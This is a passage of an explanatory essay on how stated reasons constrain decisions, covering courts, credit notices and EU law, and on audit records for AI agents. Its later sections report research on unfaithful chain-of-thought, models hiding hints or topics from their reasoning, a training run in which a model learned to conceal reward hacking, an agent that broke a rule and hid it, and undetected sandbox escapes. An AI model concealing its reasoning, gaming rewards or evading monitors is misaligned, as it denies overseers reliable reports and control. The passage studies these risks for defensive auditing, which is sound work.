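Posner's court saw that the denial was weak by comparing the judge's other reasons with the medical file. The judge had relied on a doctor's note that Bjornson had to "sit or lie down several times per day", but treated sitting down as enough. The judge also suggested that another doctor might have exaggerated out of sympathy for a patient, but that doctor did not know Bjornson and had done only one examination, paid for by a state agency. The court reversed the denial and sent the case back, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Bjornson v. Astrue*.

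A denial that contains boilerplate can still be lawful. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Loveless v. Colvin* reports that in 2016 the same court upheld a denial containing the agency's standard wording because the evidence was sufficient. The claimant's daily activities and modest medical treatment did not fit the claim of being unable to work. In a later case covered by The Indiana Lawyer, the court reversed a denial whose only explanation was that a claimant's complaints were "not reasonably consistent with the overall evidence of record". The court accepts the template only when real reasons accompany it, which is a reasonable rule but gives the agency little reason to delete the template.

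In 2016 the agency removed the term "credibility" from its guidance, and judges began to write that a claimant's statements were "not entirely consistent" with the evidence. The new wording does not show whether judges also began to examine pain more carefully, because it can be used in any denial as easily as the old wording could.

### An immigration decision with no reasons at all

US immigration authorities went further and required some decisions to be issued without reasons. The Board of Immigration Appeals hears appeals from people whom immigration judges have ordered to leave the country. To clear a backlog, the Justice Department in 2002 greatly expanded a procedure in which one Board member could reject an appeal with a prescribed sentence: "The Board affirms, without opinion, the result of the decision below." The regulation forbade the member to add any explanation and specified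 that the Board was approving the result, not necessarily the judge's reasoning.

Courts accepted the procedure and reviewed the immigration judge's reasons instead. This worked if those reasons were good, but when they were bad, the Board no longer had to show that anyone had noticed. In *Benslimane v. Gonzales* (2005), Posner reported that over the previous year his court had at least partly reversed the Board in 40% of the 136 cases it decided on the merits, compared with 18% of the 82 other civil cases that the government was defending.

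This large difference doesn't isolate the effect of the missing reasons. The 136 cases included Board decisions with explanations, and the court attributed many of the errors to the immigration judges. People also choose which decisions to appeal, so the reversal rate among appeals overstates the error rate among all decisions.

The same caution applies to disability cases. In a 2016 study for a federal advisory body, Jonah Gelbach and David Marcus found that federal trial courts sent back to the agency about 45% of the disability denials they reviewed. Published opinions are skewed even further towards reversals. In the ABA Journal article *Posner opinion takes aim at denial of disability benefits*, a claimants' lawyer said that Posner's court published most of its reversals in these cases and left most decisions in the agency's favour unpublished.

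### Why officials fall back on standard wording

The government's own explanation was caseload, and rough arithmetic shows how strong the incentive to use the template is. Suppose a judge denies 250 claims a year and would need 20 more minutes per claim, or 83 hours in total, to explain properly why the claimant's account of their pain was unconvincing. If one in 20 of those claimants goes to court and the court sends back 45% of the cases, the judge gets five or six back. At eight hours per new hearing, those take about 45 hours. The template therefore saves time even if proper explanations would have prevented every new hearing.

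The calculation leaves out the claimants, who may wait years for money they are owed. It also leaves out everyone who was wrongly denied and never appealed. An official who counts only their own hours has no reason to include either group.

Fear of reversal can also lead officials to reuse stock reasons. A sentence that has already survived an appeal is safer than a new one, which the claimant's lawyer can attack. If an official writes that a claimant "shops for groceries twice a week," the file may contradict it. Like approvers who expect to defend themselves, officials may therefore prefer the vaguest reason.

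Courts encourage this when they review the wording of a decision more closely than its substance. The Seventh Circuit recounts that in one case after *Bjornson*, a claimant argued that the judge had used a forbidden "backward" analysis because the judge stated what the claimant could do before describing some of the evidence. The order of paragraphs is weak evidence of the order in which someone thought. An agency could prevent such complaints by moving a paragraph, without changing how its judges decide cases.

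AI could make this kind of compliance much easier. Courts noticed the disability template partly because the same words kept appearing in different people's cases. A language model can write a new paragraph for each claimant that mentions their headaches and the date of their last operation, even if neither affected the decision. The text would no longer look like boilerplate, so a court would have to compare it with the file to find out whether it was.

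Some agencies already use AI when writing reasons. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Under *Chenery*, a court would judge such a regulation on the reasons in the text the department adopted, regardless of who or what drafted them. The Social Security Administration has used a program called Insight to flag likely mistakes in draft decisions, such as a job that the claimant could not do given the limits the judge has just accepted. This is closer to what the appeals courts do, since it tests whether the parts of a decision are consistent with each other.

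### Reasons for automated decisions

Lenders faced the problem of generic reasons before most public bodies did, because they began scoring applicants by formula decades ago. Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that citing "internal standards" or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough. But the official commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short or how much it mattered.

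More complex models made this rule harder to apply, because they can use data that the standard checklist does not mention. In a 2023 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders not to tick a reason on the checklist unless it was specific and accurate. Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications Based on AI* (2023) reports two of the CFPB's examples. If an algorithm rejected someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even though the two are related. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would be too vague.

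The CFPB withdrew that circular and an earlier one on complex algorithms on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in litigation. The withdrawal removed the regulator's interpretation but left Regulation B's requirement in place. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 amended the regulation in three areas, including discrimination claims based on a policy's effects. None of the three concerns the duty to state reasons.

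The Court of Justice of the European Union asked for more in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also supplied a score showing that CK's credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

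The Court held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gave CK a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". A plausible account of how such scores generally work would not be enough. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough either, because an ordinary person could not follow it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

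Suppose a lender turns someone down because they moved house four months ago. The table shows how these rules would apply to what the lender might write.

| Explanation | Legal position |
|---|---|
| "You did not meet our internal standards." | Insufficient under Regulation B |
| "Length of residence." | Acceptable under Regulation B if it was a principal reason |
| "With two years at your address, we would have accepted you." | The kind of explanation the EU court said might suffice |
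| The complete scoring formula | Insufficient on its own under the GDPR |

The third explanation is the most useful to the applicant, who learns what to correct or change. It is also the riskiest for the lender if it is false, because someone could rerun the model with a different length of residence and see whether the decision changes.

The applicant usually can't run the model, though. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed giving CK the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check the explanation. The Court of Justice did not require all this. If a firm objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the protected information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. This protects legitimate secrets and gives the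 material to someone who can test it, but only if the dispute reaches a regulator or court. CK had won a final ruling in Austria in October 2019 and was still trying to have it enforced when the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a person makes a decision with an AI system's help. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of a decision that significantly harms them. The right covers most uses the act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation, argues that such explanations must enable people to challenge the decision effectively, though the article itself doesn't set that test.

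Probably no one can rely on Article 86 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the article unchanged but postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, which now apply from 2 December 2027. Even then, systems already in use will generally fall outside the act unless their design changes significantly, according to the amended text in *AI Act Documents*. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030.

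### What gave the duty its force

In the cases where a stated reason constrained the decision maker, someone with no stake in the decision compared the reason with evidence the decision maker had not selected. Posner had the medical file, and the Supreme Court had Ross's internal documents. The person affected by a decision rarely has such evidence. Someone whose refusal letter cites "length of residence" can see that the letter gives a reason, and may be able to tell that the reason is true, but can't tell whether it is why the lender refused them.

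*Accuracy of Adverse Action Notices*, an article by the compliance firm Asurity, describes a lender that gave applicants pretextual reasons when it suspected them of credit abuse. Employees' internal messages exposed the practice, much as internal documents did in the census case. The article also mentions a 2021 CFPB lawsuit which alleged that another lender had sent nearly 72,000 inaccurate notices. If the allegation was right, the duty to give reasons had produced tens of thousands of notices that looked compliant but misinformed their readers, and it took a regulator with access to the lender's files to object.

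Having someone check the reasons against a record is not enough if a mismatch has no consequences. The usual penalty in administrative law is to send the decision back, which takes up the agency's time and gives the claimant another chance. This penalty can be weak. After the decision in *Chenery* was sent back, the Commission reached the same result with better reasons. Sending the decision back settled the census case only because the printing deadline left no time for another attempt. The EU has a stronger sanction for one situation. Its AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act, can fine companies that give it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The threat of a fine gives companies a financial reason not to mislead, which a request for clearer wording does not.

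## Justifications kept as records for later audit

An organisation could check an AI agent's justifications against other evidence after the decision, much as courts check an official's reasons. Before acting, the agent would record what it is about to do, why, which facts it relied on and what it expects to happen. The organisation would store this record, and an auditor would later compare it with what happened. The record can be useful even if it doesn't persuade anyone to approve the action.

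An agent that can edit its record after acting can rewrite its prediction to match the outcome, so the organisation has to store the record before the action, somewhere the agent can't change it. US courts apply a similar principle when they hold a government agency to the reasons it gave at the time of its decision.

### One record, field by field

Suppose that on 2 March an agent proposes to delete a folder of old sales data from a company's server, and an auditor checks the record in April.

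| Field | What the agent wrote | What the auditor found |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Delete the folder of 2025 sales data (180 GB) | The server log shows that deletion and no other |
| Claim | No program or employee still uses the folder | False: the quarterly tax report uses it |
| Evidence | Nobody has opened a file there since 5 January; Sunday's backup holds a copy | Both statements are true |
| Predicted effect | 180 GB of free space; a 2% chance that someone or something needs a file within 60 days | The space is free, but the tax report failed on 1 April |
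| What would show it wrong | A "file not found" error or a request to restore a file within 60 days | An error on 1 April |

The claim is what must be true for the deletion to be right. Here it was false, although the evidence was accurate. The tax program runs quarterly and had last run on 2 January, but the agent judged it by eight weeks of inactivity. The company can restore the folder from the backup and have its agents look back a full year before future deletions. Without a backup, the auditor would have found a more serious fault, because the agent would have cited a copy that didn't exist.

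If the agent had written only "because the files are no longer needed", an auditor would have no evidence to look up, no date by which anything should or shouldn't happen, and no event that would clearly prove the sentence wrong. When the tax report failed, someone could still defend the sentence by pointing out that nobody needed the files on 2 March. An auditor who counted it as wrong anyway couldn't tell whether the agent had misread a log, looked at too short a period or never looked.

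Specific predictions also let an auditor assess an agent over many records. If it gives a 2% chance of trouble for each of 200 deletions, about four should cause trouble. If 14 do, the agent is overconfident, since an excess that large would arise by chance less than one time in 10,000. A single failure proves little, because a deletion with an accurate 2% forecast still causes trouble one time in 50.

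An agent could make its record look good by predicting only what is certain, such as the amount of free space. The organisation should therefore choose what the agent predicts, for example by requiring it to estimate in every deletion record the chance that someone will need a deleted file within 60 days.

### When the approver sees the justification

If a person must also approve the action, the organisation has to choose whether that person sees the agent's justification before deciding, after making a provisional decision, or not at all.

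Showing the approver a justification before they decide helps them most with checking. For example, the line items on an invoice save time only if the approver has them while deciding. But an empty or misleading justification is also most likely to persuade when shown first, and the approver can repeat it as a defence if something goes wrong.

In the second arrangement, the approver sees the proposed command and any independently recorded facts, enters a provisional decision, and only then reads the agent's reason, after which they can change their decision. The organisation can compare the two decisions to measure the effect of the reasons. Suppose it plants 20 harmful requests, and an approver refuses 12 of them at first but only nine after reading the reasons, so that three more harmful requests are accepted. A second look alone might have changed some of those decisions, which the organisation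 could test by sometimes asking for a second decision without showing a reason.

However, people tend to defend positions they have already taken, as the experiment on political opinions suggested. An approver who has provisionally approved a deletion may therefore skim a reason that ought to worry them. Deciding twice also takes longer, so approvers with many requests might start clicking through the first decision to reach the second.

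A justification that only the auditor reads can't sway the approver. Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code already works without the agent's explanations. A human approver would miss some useful information without them, such as the fact that a script rebuilds the files every night. The organisation could provide some of that information by showing the approver the script's log but not the agent's argument about what the log means.

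No experiment on agents' actions seems to have compared these arrangements. The evidence on recommendations suggests that showing the reason first is risky when the reason is hard to check, but it doesn't establish which of the other two arrangements would let through fewer harmful actions.

### Whether the stated reason was the real one

An audit record would be most useful if it faithfully described what produced the action. Researchers have studied faithfulness mainly in chain-of-thought reasoning, the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers. Audit records differ because an agent writes them for a reader, but the same model produces both.

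In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added text to questions to suggest a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their written reasoning did not mention it (Mehta, 2026, *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*). In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this kind of test on newer models trained to reason at length, and again found reasoning that left out hints the models had used.

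Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal steps by which Claude added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum and another computed its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, Claude described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. That explanation correctly proves that the answer is 95, but it is unfaithful because it doesn't describe the steps Claude used.

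Mehta tested 11 models in December 2025 with multiple-choice questions that contained hints pointing to wrong answers, such as a remark that a user who is usually correct believes the answer is B. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. When Mehta told them that researchers were monitoring their reasoning, they mentioned it in 21.8%, a difference well within chance. Instructing them to report any hints raised the figure to 100%. But with that instruction, the models also reported hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none, got fewer questions right, and followed the hints more often.

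These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The 20.7% covers all trials, including those in which the model ignored the hint and had little reason to mention it. Mehta's software counted a reply as a report if it contained a word such as "hint" or "metadata", so a model that wrote "there are no hints here" may have counted as reporting one. When Mehta asked afterwards whether the models had noticed a hint, they answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta takes this as a sign that they had chosen not to report it, but the question was leading.

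Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test. A model carries out so many calculations that any account in ordinary language has to leave most of them out. An account that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete rather than false. In their experiments with three small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful. Yet when they replaced reasoning of this kind with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and the figure reached 60%. In those cases the written reasoning had helped to produce the answer, even though it did not mention the hint.

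They also had the models answer each question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava take such results as evidence of incompleteness. For an audit, though, the result is less comforting than it sounds, because a model with only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint each time would reach 90% over 16 attempts:

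1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

An agent writes one record per action. If it proposed a deletion partly because the user had complained that the project was running late, an auditor would want to know that. Leaving the complaint out makes the record incomplete rather than false, but no more useful to the auditor.

### Reasoning that is becoming harder to monitor

The models in those experiments are no longer the strongest, and newer ones depend less on written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release. Its December 2026 post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, is about "monitorability", or how well monitors can catch a system doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the post, reports that many of the properties that make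 monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

In one test, a model had to solve maths problems without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best result was on problems that would take about six minutes. As a model becomes able to work out more without writing, its written reasoning has to contain less.

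Recent models were also better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. The result shows that models can control what they write, but not that they already use this ability to hide anything.

OpenAI expects written reasoning to keep becoming a less reliable guide as models improve. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing, and that later stages of training can give models more control over what their reasoning contains. Both findings support OpenAI's expectation, though the researchers acknowledge that the measures are indirect.

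### How grading can teach concealment

If an organisation dislikes what it finds in its agents' records, training the agents to write better ones can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that shows how. Google had been penalising a model for reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task, and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

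According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common over the course of training, while terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones went from 11 to 46.

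This was one small run, which Google analysed afterwards and did not use for any production model. The result is more convincing because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, according to a Google passage quoted in the forum post *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

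A model penalised for admitting shortcuts can avoid the penalty by taking fewer of them or by admitting fewer. Training strengthens whichever behaviour raises the score, and leaving out a sentence is often easier than solving the problem properly. The same could happen with audit records. If an agent gets a lower grade whenever it writes "I did not check whether the backup is complete", it may learn to leave the sentence out and still not check. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, had already warned that the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought might be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

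An organisation could grade predictions by what happened instead of by how reassuring they sound. One standard way is to set

penalty = (stated chance of harm − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an agent's best estimate of the chance of harm is 10%. If it states 10%, its average penalty is 0.090. If it states a more comforting 1%, the average penalty is 0.098. On average, it does best by stating what it actually estimates.

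This rule covers only the predictions in a record, not the reasons. It also fails if the agent can keep a harmful outcome out of the log, since the harm would then count as a 0. Nobody seems to have tested whether agents trained this way write more honest records.

### Checking a false record against other logs

An auditor can use a recorded justification without believing it is sincere. Suppose an agent proposes a deletion and gives the reason "Sunday's backup holds a copy." The auditor can check that claim against the backup system's own log. If the claim is false, the check exposes an error that an empty reason would not have revealed. So if someone checks the records, an agent that invents evidence risks being caught each time it makes a specific claim.

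*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent that got an unexpected response from a tool, broke an explicit rule, hid this from the user and produced plausible justifications. The agent's written reasoning revealed what it had done. Even without that reasoning, a log of the agent's actions kept by another program could have shown the violation.

An AI agent's written reasoning is sometimes the only sign of trouble. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail in those cases. An auditor who checks a record only against the agent's own reasoning has no independent evidence, because the agent wrote both.

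Independent logs have gaps too. In one of UK AISI's tests, researchers told models to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, which don't count as attempts, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. An auditor has more time than the monitor, but can still miss harmful behaviour with only an action log to read.

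Checking facts also can't expose a record that is accurate but omits the real reason for a decision. Checking the facts in Wilbur Ross's memo on the census would not have revealed why he wanted to add the citizenship question. An agent could cite a real backup and a real access log for a deletion it proposed for some other reason. If the folder is unused, that deletion does the company no harm. But the auditor learns little about what the agent will do when its real reason and its stated one would lead to different actions.

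### The EU's logging duty

The EU's AI Act requires logs but not justifications. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system and monitor how it performs in use. A guide by aai-institute notes that the act does not give specific guidance on which data to record. A company could therefore log every command an agent ran without storing any claim, evidence or prediction to compare the commands with.

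Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Organisations that use the systems must also keep logs for at least six months, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*. Six months would be long enough to investigate the failed tax report. If the deleted folder had instead held data for an annual report due in December, a company that kept its logs for only six months would have erased the March entry before anyone noticed the loss.

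Like the right to an explanation, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the act lists as high-risk. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had come out, on quality management. An agent that only tidies up a company's files would usually fall outside both groups, so any audit records its owner kept would be voluntary.

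### The cost of audit and the problem of delay

Short records take little storage, but checking them against other logs takes someone's time. Suppose an agent makes 3,000 requests a month and an auditor checks 300 of them at random, spending 15 minutes on each, or 75 hours in total. If 1% of the records contain a false claim, the auditor has about a 95% chance of coming across at least one, which is enough to reveal a recurring problem.

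The same sample is likely to miss rare disasters. If three of the 3,000 actions were harmful, there is about a 73% chance that the auditor's 300 include none of them. The organisation would do better to examine every action that was expensive or hard to undo and take a small random sample of the rest. It should not announce which actions it will check, because UK AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them.

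At €60 an hour, those 75 hours a month would cost €54,000 a year. For comparison, Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, cites a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for complying with the act's rules on certain high-risk systems, not just for audits. Software could do some of the checking, such as confirming that a backup exists. But if software can do a check cheaply, it should do so before the deletion, when a failed check can still prevent it. Auditors would then handle the questions that need human judgement or can't be answered until later.

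Even a good audit happens after the agent has acted. If an agent makes five deletions a day with the same faulty method and an auditor reads its records once a month, it may make 150 deletions before anyone corrects it. The records may show how the files were lost, but the company needs backups to restore them.

Sometimes an organisation can make an action reversible for long enough to test the prediction. The agent could have moved the sales data to a holding area for 60 days and deleted it only if no program or employee had tried to use it. The tax report would still have failed on 1 April, but someone could have moved the folder back within minutes, even without a backup. The company would have had to wait two months to free up the 180 GB.

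A holding period can't do the same for an email or a public post. If an agent is about to email a customer list to the wrong address, a delay will reveal the mistake only if someone checks the message before it goes out. Afterward, an auditor can find out who received the list and what reason the agent gave, but can't undo the disclosure.
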